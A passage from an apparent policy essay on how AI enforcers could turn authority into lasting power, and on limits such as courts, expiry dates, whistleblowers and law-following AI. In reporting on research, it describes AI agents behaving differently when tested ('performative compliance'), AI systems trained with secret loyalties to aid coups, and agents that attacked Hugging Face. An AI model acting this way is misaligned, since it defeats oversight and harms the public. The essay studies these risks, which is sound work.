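The United States already restricts AI abroad without a treaty by controlling chip exports. Since October 2022 it has required licences to sell advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment to China. The rules also cover many chips made abroad with American technology, including in Taiwan. American data centres need no licence to buy the chips. The Commerce Department, which used the same body of law against Anthropic in June 2026, checks buyers, grants or refuses licences and penalises companies that evade the rules.

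Export controls can slow a rival, but they are a poor way to enforce rules of conduct. A careful Chinese laboratory faces much the same limits as a reckless one, and it can't regain access by improving its safety tests. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have extended controls on advanced AI chips to most of the world. It let 18 close partners buy chips almost freely, capped sales to about 120 other countries and shut out states such as China and Russia. Even Poland, a NATO ally, faced a cap. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, before companies had to comply.

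Trump has also traded access to chips for money. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China. That December Trump said he would allow sales of a stronger Nvidia chip, the H200, in return for 25%. Taking a share of the revenue does not reduce the security risk of a sale, so these deals suggest that the controls serve trade policy as well as security. That makes it harder to persuade other states that the controls enforce a common rule.

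Hendrycks and colleagues favour a narrower use, in which the major powers work together to keep advanced chips away from terrorists and small pariah states. They would add location-reporting features to chips, which could help with smuggling cases like the one the Commerce Department suspected at Megaspeed. Whoever receives the reports could also watch lawful owners.

Countries that control other supplies can retaliate. In October 2025 China announced strict export controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for chips and magnets, then suspended the controls for a year after Trump met Xi Jinping. Chip controls also give China a strong reason to build its own supply chain. If it succeeds, the United States will lose leverage, and inspectors under any future treaty will have more factories to monitor.

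### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI, but not to any inspection or punishment. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported the agreement after Trump and Xi's September summit. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the Chinese one keeps the term "AI". Both governments promise an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents.

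The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, gave more detail in November. He expects the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release and to discuss how to keep human judgment "firmly in command", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that he planned to advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, where Trump was due to meet Xi for the third time this year.

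The incident channel would work only if each government learned of incidents in its own country. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need to require major AI companies to report serious cases, then agree on which ones to pass on. The United States has no such federal requirement, though Clayton's task force is considering one. Triolo thinks an agent that broke into websites in the other country would likely trigger use of the channel. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects it to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

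A high threshold would let each government reveal less about its companies' work, but it would leave out many early warnings. Suppose an American developer's agent entered a hospital's computers in Chengdu. Washington could help Beijing stop it by explaining how it worked, but Chinese agencies might learn a new method of attack from the explanation, so Washington might be tempted to wait. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

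Even two governments that wanted to cooperate could not report an incident they did not know about. OpenAI itself was slow to recognise what its agents were doing before they attacked Hugging Face. If those agents had instead broken into the hospital in Chengdu, the hospital's staff might well have noticed before anyone in Washington could use the channel.

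## How enforcement authority can become lasting power

A government that wanted to learn of such break-ins sooner would have to watch its AI companies more closely. Its officials would then also learn the companies' secrets and breaches, and could use that knowledge to get things unrelated to AI safety. If they used it to stop anyone from replacing them, their power would last.

Most enforcers never gain lasting power. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) describe a sequence in which people hand important decisions to AI systems, lose influence and then lose any realistic way to regain it. They warn that evidence for one step does not establish the next, since people who delegate a decision may still be able to take it back. The same is true when people give authority to a human enforcer, so a claim that this authority will become lasting power needs evidence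 for each step.

### Inside information

An enforcer cannot know in advance which records will reveal a breach, so it collects many that don't, and some of those may be useful for other purposes. An official who comes across a minister's private conversations with a chatbot can influence the minister without making a threat, as long as the minister knows the official has them.

J. Edgar Hoover ran the FBI and its predecessor from 1924 until his death in 1972, and he kept sensitive files on public figures in his own office. In 1962 he told the White House that the bureau knew about John F. Kennedy's contacts with a woman who was also close to a Chicago gangster. Historians disagree about whether he meant this as a threat. In 1964, Lyndon Johnson exempted him from compulsory retirement at 70. Richard Nixon wanted to replace him in 1971 but worried aloud, in a taped White House conversation,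 that Hoover might bring the administration down with him, and Hoover stayed in office.

The Senate's Church Committee investigated the FBI after Hoover's death and reported in 1976 that the bureau's headquarters alone held more than 500,000 domestic intelligence files. The bureau had justified its surveillance of Martin Luther King by claiming that communists might be influencing him, and Attorney General Robert Kennedy approved wiretaps on King's telephones in 1963. The bureau then bugged King's hotel rooms, and in 1964 it sent him a recording with an anonymous letter that he understood as an invitation to kill himself. Kennedy had approved some of the surveillance, but nobody outside the bureau controlled how it used the information it collected.

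Hoover's agents had to choose whom to bug, but millions of people now voluntarily type their worries into chatbots. An AI enforcer that could read those conversations would have far more material than Hoover had. It would have much less if, like METR at Anthropic, it could not see customer data.

### Selective enforcement

Suppose a company has broken a rule that carries a fine of €600 million, the most that the European Commission could normally impose on an AI developer with annual sales of €20 billion. The company's expected penalty is:

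expected penalty = p × F

F is the fine and p is the probability that the company will have to pay it. If a friendly official handles the case and p is 0.05, the expected penalty is €30 million. If a hostile official raises p to 0.8, the expected penalty rises to €480 million. A risk-neutral company, which cares only about the average outcome, would therefore concede up to €450 million for lenient treatment.

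The concession could be money, but the official might prefer the company to drop a lawsuit, hand over data on a critic or make its chatbot more polite about the government. The rule doesn't change, so outsiders may see only an investigation that ended quietly. Courts limit such bargaining, because an official with a weak case can't credibly threaten to win it. The company must also trust the official to keep the bargain, and a successor might reopen the case.

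Selective enforcement is most effective when nearly everyone has broken the rules. Mikhail Khodorkovsky, the head of the Russian oil company Yukos, was financing opposition parties when police arrested him in October 2003. Yukos had cut its taxes by selling oil through shell companies in low-tax regions, and other Russian oil companies had used similar schemes. The tax authorities demanded more than $20 billion from Yukos. In December 2004 the state auctioned Yukos's main production business, which state-owned Rosneft soon acquired. Seeing this, other rich businessmen mostly stayed out of opposition politics.

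Political motive was hard to prove even in the Yukos case. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2011 that Russia had violated the company's rights, but found that Yukos had not proved that the state had misused the law for political ends. An AI developer might find such misuse even harder to prove, because a rule that requires "adequate" risk assessment lets an official find fault with almost any company and give a plausible technical reason for choosing one over another.

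### Barriers that protect incumbents

An enforcer that decides who may enter an industry makes its permits valuable. Companies that already have one have a reason to support the enforcer, because a successor that granted permits more freely would expose them to competition.

The US Civil Aeronautics Board controlled which airlines could fly between states, on which routes and at what fares. The 1938 law that set up this system gave permits to the existing airlines, and the board did not admit a new major airline for the next forty years. Between 1950 and 1974 it received 79 applications from companies that wanted to offer scheduled domestic flights, and granted none. The board did not have to be corrupt to protect the incumbents, because it could argue that too much competition might bankrupt airlines and leave small towns without flights.

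A licence to train frontier models could have a similar effect. Suppose five developers hold licences and each earns an extra €1 billion a year because nobody else can get one. Together they could spend hundreds of millions a year defending the licensing agency and still profit. Potential competitors would struggle to organise against them, since many would not exist yet.

The Civil Aeronautics Board's barriers to entry did more to enrich airlines than to give power to the board's officials, who could not keep the profits or run an airline themselves. A body that enforces rules on AI would be in a stronger position than those officials if it also built or used the technology it denied to others.

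### Exemption of the enforcer's own AI

A state that restricts everyone else's models may exempt its own, arguing that the police should be better equipped than the people they police. Suppose the enforcer and the developers start at the same level of capability, but the enforcer's capability doubles every year while the rules slow everyone else to a doubling every two years.

| Years since the exemption began | Enforcer | Others | Enforcer's lead |
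|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 | 256 | 16 | 16 |

After four years the enforcer is four times as capable as the others. If it then gave up the exemption and grew at the same rate as they did, it would keep that fourfold lead.

AI capability has no agreed unit, so the meaning of a factor of 4 depends on what the enforcer has four times as much of. Four times as many agents could search for four times as many software flaws, but a score four times as high on an easy test might make no practical difference. The calculation also leaves out leaks. The others might copy the enforcer's methods or hire its staff, and spies might steal the model itself.

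The English East India Company shows how an exemption can grow into much wider power. In 1717 the Mughal emperor exempted the company's trade in Bengal from customs duties. Its employees claimed the exemption for their private trade as well, and after the company's army installed a new ruler in 1757, local customs officers could do little to stop them. In 1763 a later ruler, Mir Qasim, abolished the duties for everyone so that local merchants could compete. The company's council in Calcutta objected to losing its advantage. The company won the war that followed, and in 1765 it obtained the right to collect Bengal's taxes. Its army contributed as much to this outcome as the exemption did, but profits from privileged trade had given its employees a strong reason to fight.

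A modern enforcer could get an exemption much more easily. Under the American AI Security Act, the National Security Agency would review developers' models before release. If no comparable body reviewed the models the agency used for spying, the agency could delay everyone's capabilities except its own.

### Dependence on a network

An enforcer can also gain power over people outside its jurisdiction if they depend on a network it controls. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which an actor can exploit its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage. Farrell and Newman (2019), who coined the term in *Weaponized Interdependence*, identify two ways to do this. A state with authority over a network's hubs can use them to gather information (the panopticon effect) or to cut opponents off (the chokepoint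 effect).

The main example is SWIFT, a messaging system that banks use to arrange international payments. Its founders in the 1970s wanted to replace telegrams and telex with something more efficient. Each bank that joined made the system more useful to the others, and by 2016 it served about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. Nobody had designed it as a means of enforcement. When an international body against money laundering asked for its records in 1992, SWIFT refused and compared itself to a telephone operator.

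SWIFT gave way after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The US Treasury issued subpoenas that SWIFT could not easily resist, partly because it kept a copy of its records in Virginia. For several years, SWIFT secretly supplied data that the Treasury used to trace terrorists' money. European civil-liberties advocates objected when the programme became public, but Farrell and Newman find that the dominant coalition in EU politics quietly approved, provided that the United States shared what it learned.

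SWIFT became a chokepoint in 2012, when the EU, under American pressure, banned it from serving listed Iranian banks, including the central bank. The ban cut those banks off from the usual means of international payment, and Iran made lifting it a priority in the negotiations over its nuclear programme. In 2018 the United States left the resulting nuclear agreement and threatened sanctions again. The EU opposed this, but SWIFT cut off major Iranian banks anyway. A system that had served a joint policy in 2012 thus helped the United States impose one that its allies rejected.

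A state needs suitable laws and agencies to exploit a hub. The EU had authority over SWIFT, which is based in Belgium, but its scattered financial regulators could not use it without agreement among the member states. The United States read enormous amounts of internet traffic but mostly did not cut other countries off, because it lacked the legal means and thought an open internet served its interests. In 2016 it even gave up its contract with the private body that manages internet domain names, after years of pressure from other governments.

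Coercion can also drive people away from a network. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye expected dependence on American hubs to lessen as other hubs developed, and in 2018 Germany's foreign minister called for separate European payment channels. Farrell and Newman doubted that the EU could build institutions to rival the American ones. A new payment system is of little use until many banks join, so each bank has a reason to wait for the others.

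AI could create similar hubs in data centres, leading models and registries of agents. The June 2026 letter from the Commerce Department, for instance, cut off two models for users in every country. If hospitals and courts abroad relied on an American model, the department's officials would have influence over them that their own legislatures had never granted. An open-weight model running on local machines would be harder to cut off, even if it was less capable.

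### Entrenchment

None of these advantages lasts if voters or legislators can take it away. Power becomes entrenched when the enforcer can influence who may remove it or what those people are allowed to do.

Iran's Guardian Council is an unusually clear example of how enforcement authority can become lasting power. The supreme leader appoints its six clerics, and parliament elects its six lawyers from the judiciary's nominees. The constitution lets the council supervise elections, and in 1991 the council interpreted this as a power to bar candidates, including candidates for the assembly that can dismiss the supreme leader. A reformist parliament passed a bill to limit this power, but the council also reviews legislation, and it rejected the bill in 2003. Before the next election, it disqualified more than 2,000 candidates, including about 80 sitting members of parliament.

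An AI enforcer could do something similar without barring anyone from office. Suppose it had to approve the models that parties used to write to voters, or that newspapers used to search leaked documents. It could delay approval until after an election to weaken a party that had promised to abolish it. Officials could blame the delay on a safety test, and if the test was secret, the party might be unable to prove otherwise.

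### Near-complete detection

Human enforcers miss most minor breaches because they can't watch everyone. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) warns that AI agents could replace this partial enforcement with "perfect enforcement", finding and punishing even trivial breaches.

Better detection allows milder penalties. In the public goods example, an enforcer that caught every breach could deter free riding with a third of the fine it would need if it caught only one in three. Penalties would also fall on everyone who broke the rule instead of on an unlucky few.

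But better detection also makes an official's discretion more valuable. Suppose the fine is again €600 million and an official can ignore any breach the system finds. If the system finds 5% of breaches, a promise to ignore them is worth at most €30 million to the company. If it finds 80%, the promise is worth up to €480 million. The favour an official can grant becomes 16 times as valuable, unless fines fall to match or someone stops officials from ignoring cases.

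If penalties were automatic, officials could not sell leniency, but bad laws would become harder to change. Gay people in many countries could build movements against the laws that criminalised them partly because the police did not catch everyone. Kolt fears that perfect enforcement would suppress civil disobedience, and that people who wanted to challenge a law in court might suffer its penalties before a judge heard them. He also expects that AI agents could rewrite rules faster than people can learn them, or set standards of care that no human can meet. Such rules would fail Fuller's tests even if the agents applied them consistently.

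A system that detects nearly everything can still misinterpret it. Kolt expects most legal AI to rely on a handful of underlying models. If the same model helped to write a rule, enforce it and hear the appeal, it might repeat the same mistake at each stage. He also points out that very capable agents might commit breaches that people cannot recognise, and that today's agents already behave differently when they detect that someone is testing them. Monitoring could therefore cover nearly everything ordinary people do while missing much of what the most capable AI systems do.

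Kolt thinks such agents may eventually influence the rules that bind them. Anthropic already credits several Claude models with helping to draft the document that guides Claude's behaviour. People at the company remain in charge of that text, but an agent that drafted public regulations could weaken them without legislators noticing.

### AI-enabled coups and officials who might refuse

Every government before AI needed people to carry out its orders, and sometimes those people refused. In September 1972, Nixon's White House counsel, John Dean, gave the head of the federal tax service, Johnnie Walters, a list of hundreds of people linked to Nixon's election opponent and asked him to investigate them. Walters showed the list to the treasury secretary, George Shultz, who told him to do nothing, and Walters locked it in his safe.

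Refusing an order can also stop a seizure of power. When South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law in December 2024, soldiers entered the parliament building. One of their commanders later testified that he had not carried out an order to drag the members out. Within hours of the declaration, 190 members had voted to lift martial law.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could remove this obstacle by replacing the people whose cooperation a coup needs. It describes three dangers:

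- **Loyalty to leaders:** a head of state or company could replace soldiers and staff with AI systems that obey him personally.
- **Secret loyalties:** someone could train a system to appear to serve the public while advancing one person's interests, and it might pass that loyalty on to the systems it helps build.
- **Exclusive access:** a small group could keep the best systems for planning, hacking or weapons development to itself.

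An AI enforcer could be exposed to all of these. Its leaders might command thousands of inspecting agents, its software would run inside other organisations, and it might have exclusive access to dangerous models for testing.

Replacing staff with AI agents also makes an illegal order easier to hide. Suppose an enforcer gives such an order to 10,000 people, and each independently has a 0.1% chance of revealing it. The chance that nobody reveals it is about 0.005%. If AI agents do the work and only 10 people need to know, that chance rises to about 99%.

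Officials are not fully independent of one another, because they share loyalties and fear the same punishments. Thousands of people worked for J. Edgar Hoover at the FBI, but the public learned of its secret campaign against political groups only after burglars stole files from one of its offices in 1971. Replacing officials with machines would remove the safeguard they provide, though that safeguard has often failed.

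AI systems might also refuse illegal orders more reliably than people do. If a developer trained a model to reject a command to arrest legislators, every copy might reject it, whereas a general whose colonel refused could look for another who would obey. But whoever controls the training could remove the refusal. The argument about coups also assumes that AI can take over most of the work of soldiers and officials. A state that used AI only to read test logs would still need people to make arrests.

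### Bostrom's argument for pervasive monitoring

Despite these dangers, some people think that much closer monitoring may be necessary. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Humanity has so far drawn mostly beneficial balls, but it cannot put one back, and one still in the urn might destroy the civilisation that draws it.

He imagines that physicists in the 1930s had found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. No government could have confiscated all the ingredients or kept the method secret for ever. His argument for monitoring in such a case runs roughly as follows:

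1. If technology keeps developing, it may at some point let individuals or small groups cause mass destruction with easily available materials.
2. A few people would do so even if they were certain to be caught.
3. Threats of punishment cannot stop those people, so the state has to intercept them before they act.
4. To do this reliably, it must be able to monitor everyone in real time.
5. Such a system takes years to build, but the warning might come only hours or days ahead.
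6. Therefore there is a considerable reason to develop the capacity in advance.

Bostrom's broader hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't prevent every serious crime, no institution can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary widely. Devastation means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a loss of more than half of global economic output for over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

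The number of people in the second premise matters a great deal. Bostrom considers it plausible that more than one person in a million would cause such destruction, which is more than 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion. A police force that stopped 99.9% of 8,000 people would still miss 8, each able to destroy a city. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that not many people want to cause a global catastrophe. If the figure were one in a billion, there would be only 8 such people in the world, and ordinary police work might have a chance of stopping them.

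That post also questions whether technological development has to continue. Bostrom doubts that the world could give up technology in general, though he supports slowing particular dangerous kinds and speeding up protective ones. His argument is weaker if a government can control the ingredients of dangerous technologies. He suggests, for example, having a few closely monitored companies synthesise DNA for everyone instead of letting anyone buy a machine to do it.

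Training a frontier model requires scarce equipment, so an enforcer could monitor large data centres and leave most people alone. The case for monitoring individuals would become stronger if a model that could help to kill millions ran on a home computer. Whether that happens depends on how much computing power such abilities come to require and whether developers publish the weights of models that have them.

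Bostrom describes a possible system for monitoring everyone, in which people would wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones around the neck, and AI would send anything suspicious to human officers. He estimates that this would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of the world's economic output. One country's system would not be enough, because a single malicious use of a biological weapon could kill billions. Either a global institution would have to make every state take part, or one superpower would have to be strong enough to impose the system.

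He calls a monitoring system kept in reserve "turnkey totalitarianism", since a future government would only have to switch it on. Technical safeguards might reduce the danger, such as requiring several independent parties to approve each use. He also argues that a careful system built in calm times might prevent people from building a worse one in a panic. These replies depend on the approving parties staying independent, and Iran's elections show how an enforcer can gain influence over the people meant to check it.

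Bostrom offers one reason for governments to build this system, but he does not judge whether it outweighs the reasons against or conclude that they should build it. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay critical of his proposal, initially blurred the difference between offering a reason and reaching a conclusion, and its author conceded the point after a reader objected. Among the reasons against, Bostrom mentions that a world government captured by a harmful ideology might permanently end political progress, because it might never let anyone try an alternative.

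### Caplan on stable totalitarianism

The economist Bryan Caplan addressed that danger in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008). A totalitarian government tries to control nearly every part of life. His argument has five main steps:

1. Totalitarian governments have killed tens of millions of people.
2. The worst ones became milder or collapsed largely because their leaders died and less committed people succeeded them, or because foreign rivals defeated or outperformed them.
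3. Technology could remove the problem of succession by prolonging leaders' lives or identifying disloyal successors.
4. A world government would have no foreign rivals.
5. A totalitarian world government could therefore last for a very long time.

Some historical evidence supports the second step. Nikita Khrushchev relaxed Stalin's terror, Deng Xiaoping abandoned much of Mao's programme, and foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany. East Germans could see on West German television how much better their neighbours lived. But North Korea has passed power from father to son twice and remained far poorer than South Korea for decades without collapsing, so succession and foreign comparison don't always bring such governments down. This weakens Caplan's historical explanation, but it also suggests that a totalitarian state could last even without controlling the world.

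A ruler could also use AI to avoid the problem of succession, by training systems to enforce his aims after his death. These systems would not age or need to choose heirs, but they would not guarantee stability, since they might fail or rival officials might fight over who could change them.

Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. His estimate fell to 0.1% if the number of countries did not decrease and rose to 25% if only one remained. These are guesses, but they show how much his conclusion depends on the fourth step. If such a government would be exactly as bad as the catastrophe that a world enforcer was meant to prevent, then on Caplan's figures, uniting the world would be worthwhile only if it reduced the chance of that catastrophe by about 25 percentage points.

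Bostrom's hypothesis suggests that a world without strong enforcement is dangerous, while Caplan argues that it is dangerous to put all enforcement in one place. An arrangement among several states to monitor only dangerous technology would avoid much of the risk Caplan describes, but would leave some of the risk Bostrom describes.

### Enforcers that Congress abolished

The CAB kept new airlines out for forty years, but it could not prevent its own abolition. Airlines that flew within a single state did not need its permission, and two of them, Pacific Southwest in California and Southwest in Texas, charged about half as much as the airlines it regulated did for similar distances. In 1975 Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings that publicised the difference. Jimmy Carter then appointed the economist Alfred Kahn to lead the board, and Kahn began loosening its controls. The incumbents were divided,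 as United Airlines, the largest, came to support deregulation. Congress passed a law in 1978 to phase out the controls, and the board closed at the end of 1984.

The Interstate Commerce Commission lasted 108 years. Congress created it in 1887 to stop railways from treating customers unfairly, but the courts left it with little power, and it lost 15 of the 16 cases that reached the Supreme Court by 1905. Congress strengthened it in 1906 and gave it authority over road haulage in 1935. The commission then restricted entry to the haulage industry so tightly that permits became valuable property. Two laws passed in 1980 removed most of its control over railways and lorries, and Congress abolished it at the end of 1995.

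| Enforcer | Main source of power | Hold over those who could remove it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI under Hoover | Secret files | Strong, because presidents feared them | Hoover served under eight presidents |
| Guardian Council | Barring candidates and rejecting laws | Very strong | It rejected the bill that would have limited it |
| Civil Aeronautics Board | Permits, routes and fares | Weak, mainly through airlines' lobbying | Congress abolished it |
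| Interstate Commerce Commission | Permits and rates | Weak, mainly through lobbying by hauliers and their union | Congress abolished it after 108 years |

These cases count against the claim that enforcement authority inevitably becomes lasting power. An agency can control an entire industry without being able to control the politicians above it. Barriers to entry seem much less dangerous on their own than secret information or control over elections. But four enforcers are too few to prove a general rule, and the two that Congress abolished worked in a democracy with other strong institutions.

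The CAB also fell partly because some airlines operated outside its jurisdiction and showed the public that air travel could be better without its control. A world AI enforcer would leave no such comparison. If it blocked a model that could have found a drug to cure a disease, nobody could point to a country where patients were already taking that drug.

### Power without an enforcer

Power can still concentrate when an enforcer is abolished or never created. In 1872, before the Interstate Commerce Commission existed, several railways made a secret agreement with a group of oil refiners that included John D. Rockefeller. The railways would charge the group less than its competitors and pay it part of what those competitors paid. Public protests ended the scheme within months, before it took effect, but by then Rockefeller had bought 22 of the 26 competing refineries in Cleveland. By 1880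 his company, Standard Oil, controlled about 90% of American refining, and it kept much of that power until the Supreme Court broke it up in 1911.

Leading AI developers can already take several of the same steps as a public enforcer. They can read many of their users' conversations, choose which customers get their best models, and write rules that bind their users but not themselves. The calculation about exemption also applies to a developer that keeps its best models for its own research and sells weaker ones. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar include the heads of AI companies among those who might stage a coup.

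Companies face limits that governments often don't. A developer can't lawfully imprison its critics, and customers who dislike its terms can switch to a rival as long as close rivals exist. OpenAI's reversal over Cursor suggests that commercial interests can make access negotiable. These limits would weaken if one developer moved far ahead, because its customers would have no equivalent product and politicians might hesitate to punish a company the armed forces relied on.

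Governments and companies may also combine their power. An understaffed agency might use a leading developer's model to search other companies' records for breaches. Kolt warns that companies could direct such AI agents to enforce some laws and ignore others for their own benefit. The developer would then be able to influence investigations of its rivals, and the agency would be reluctant to shut down a model it needed.

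## Limits on the enforcer

If an enforcer might misuse its power, someone has to watch the enforcer. But that watcher might be corrupt too, and so might whoever watches the watcher. The Roman poet Juvenal raised this problem when he asked who would guard the guards that husbands set over their wives.

In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, the economist Leonid Hurwicz (2007) accepts that an endless chain of dishonest guards is logically possible but denies that it is inevitable. Some people, whom he calls intervenors, are honest and powerful enough to stop others from cheating. Even without them, self-interest can end the chain. For example, inspectors might take bribes and share the money with their supervisors. If the supervisors hold elected office, voters can remove them, which gives them a reason to stop the bribery. The chain can end with the voters because they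 are the people the inspectors were supposed to protect.

Voters can check an enforcer's abuse of power only if they hear about it and can vote freely. An official who quietly drops a case in return for a favour may leave nothing for them to discover, and people in other countries have no vote.

Hurwicz also describes a circle of three guards. The first watches a treasure, the second watches the first, the third watches the second, and the first also watches the third. This works if watching someone is enough to keep them honest, but the three could also agree to steal the treasure together. If it were worth €90 million, each would get €30 million, and a reward for informing would have to compete with that. If nine guards split it, each would get only €10 million, and any of them could expose the theft. A larger circle is therefore harder to corrupt, as long as its members can't remove one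 another. That condition failed in Iran when the Guardian Council barred members of the parliament that had tried to limit it.

### Separate bodies and courts

One way to create such a circle is to have different bodies write the rules, inspect and punish. An inspector then has less leniency to sell and cannot invent an offence to fit a disliked company. Under American workplace safety law, the Labor Department writes the rules and inspects workplaces, but an employer can contest a penalty before a separate review commission. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates air crashes but cannot fine airlines or change the rules. Congress made it fully independent of the Transportation Department in 1974 because an investigator may have to blame the department's own aviation regulator. A comparable board for AI could have investigated the July attack without waiting for an invitation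 from OpenAI.

A system of separate bodies can fail when one of them stops working. The workplace safety commission has three seats and needs two members to decide a case. It lost its quorum in April 2023, and by the spring of 2025 it had no members. A government could deny companies an appeal, or leave penalties unresolved, by not filling the seats.

Courts are the usual outside check, but lawsuits deter officials less than they deter companies. According to Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), this is because officials often have legal immunity, their employers usually pay any damages, and a president may pardon their crimes. Governments therefore rely heavily on measures that prevent abuse, such as court orders and requirements that several bodies approve a decision.

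A judge who approves measures in advance may hear only the enforcer's side. The American court that authorises surveillance of suspected spies and terrorists had rejected only about a dozen of more than 30,000 applications by 2012. Its defenders point out that judges often made the government revise an application before approving it. But in 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in approved applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign. An enforcer with secret evidence about an AI model could mislead judges in the same way. A lawyer with a security clearance could argue the developer's side, and the surveillance court has been able to appoint similar outside advisers since 2015.

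### Published reasons and expiry dates

Published reasons help outsiders spot selective enforcement. If an agency explains that it blocked a model because it helped with cyberattacks in 5% of tests, people can ask why a rival model that helped in 8% is still on sale.

Officials can publish a respectable reason for a decision and keep the real one to themselves. In 2019 the US Supreme Court concluded that the Commerce Department's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census seemed contrived. The judges could tell because the lawsuit had uncovered internal emails and testimony. Even judges often deliberately leave part of their reasoning out of their opinions, as Lawfare's report notes. AI may make the problem worse, since an agency could have a model draft fifty plausible pages defending any decision. Published reasons are therefore more useful when a court or an inspector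 can compare them with the internal records.

If an enforcer's power has an expiry date, its supporters need a majority to keep it, whereas otherwise its critics would need a majority to remove it. In 2001 Congress put expiry dates on 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. It also renewed a power that the NSA was secretly using to collect records of millions of Americans' telephone calls. The renewal votes did little to restrain the agency while most people did not know how it was using the power. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden revealed it.

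An expiry date is a weaker limit if the person who holds the power can extend it. An American national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents have renewed the one Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 for more than four decades. A useful power can also lapse by accident. In July 2023 the United States lost its antiterrorism rules for chemical plants because one senator objected to a quick vote, although the House had voted almost unanimously to renew them. The law could let an AI enforcer's ordinary inspections continue by default but make its power to block models expire unless the legislature renews it.

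### The enforcer's own AI and staff

An enforcer that has to follow its own rules is less likely to gain a lead over everyone else. American nuclear weapons plants show the danger of leaving a powerful agency to police itself. In 1989 FBI agents raided Rocky Flats, an Energy Department plutonium plant in Colorado, to investigate environmental crimes. The company that ran the plant later pleaded guilty and paid $18.5 million. In 1992 Congress made clear that states could fine federal sites for breaking hazardous waste laws.

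AI rules for the American government still leave large gaps. White House guidance from April 2025 requires agencies to take precautions with "high-impact" AI, but it lets them waive the requirements. It also does not cover national security systems, which are the most likely to give officials abilities that nobody else has. An agency could keep such a system secret from the public and still let inspectors from another branch of government test it.

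The enforcer's staff may be the only people who know that it is cheating. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes whistleblower programmes among six ways to check whether states are keeping an AI agreement. These programmes need no new technology, and staff could report in confidence to a designated body instead of the press. But their success depends on how many people know of a breach and how loyal they are. If legal protection raised each of ten officials' chance of revealing an illegal order from 0.1% to 5%, the chance of at least one revealing it would rise from about 1% to about 40%.

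That protection has to survive a hostile government. Thomas Drake, an NSA official, complained through official channels about surveillance programmes before he went to a reporter. In 2010 prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act, then dropped the serious charges the next year when he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour. Many federal employees can take complaints to an inspector general, but Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025. A judge later ruled that Trump had broken the law by not giving Congress notice and reasons, but did not reinstate the inspectors.

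### AI systems that refuse unlawful orders

An agency that replaces staff with AI agents has fewer people who might expose or refuse an illegal order. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose training agents to refuse such orders, at least in government and other high-stakes work. They contrast these agents with "AI henchmen", which obey the person in charge and follow the law only when breaking it might harm that person. They would also keep AI agents out of certain government jobs unless tests showed that the agents rigorously followed the law, much as serious criminals are usually barred from joining the FBI.

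In one example, a prisoner will lose some of his eyesight unless he takes medicine every day. A warden forges a doctor's note to stop the medicine as a punishment. The prisoner can sue the warden, and the state will probably pay the damages. If an AI agent ran the prison and did the same thing, the prisoner might have nobody to sue, because the agent is not a person under the relevant law, the medical staff were deceived, and the state may be immune. An agent that refused to forge the note would be worth more to him than any right to sue.

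An agent that refuses illegal orders in tests may obey them later. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, calls this "performative compliance" and cites experiments in which models recognised a test and adjusted their behaviour to pass it. She recommends monitoring agents after deployment and restricting what they can do. She also doubts that following the law avoids difficult questions about values. An agent that followed only the letter of the law could exploit loopholes, but one that followed its spirit would have to make moral judgments about what each law is for.

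The law can also be uncertain. An agent could try to predict how a court would rule, but in 2026 two American courts reached opposite conclusions about the Pentagon's closely related sanctions on Anthropic. Agents that refused every doubtful order would block much lawful enforcement, while agents that refused only clearly illegal orders would probably have carried out both sanctions. Law-following AI is therefore better suited to stopping a flagrant abuse, such as an order to arrest legislators before a vote, than to settling how far an agency's powers extend.

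Some dangerous orders may be legal because legislators had only human officials in mind. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that actions that are harmless when people take them can be harmful when AI systems take them at enormous speed or scale. For example, a law that lets a police officer read public posts might also let a million agents compile a file on every citizen. An agent trained to follow that law would have no reason to refuse such an order unless the legislature changed the law.

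### Checking compute without seeing the work

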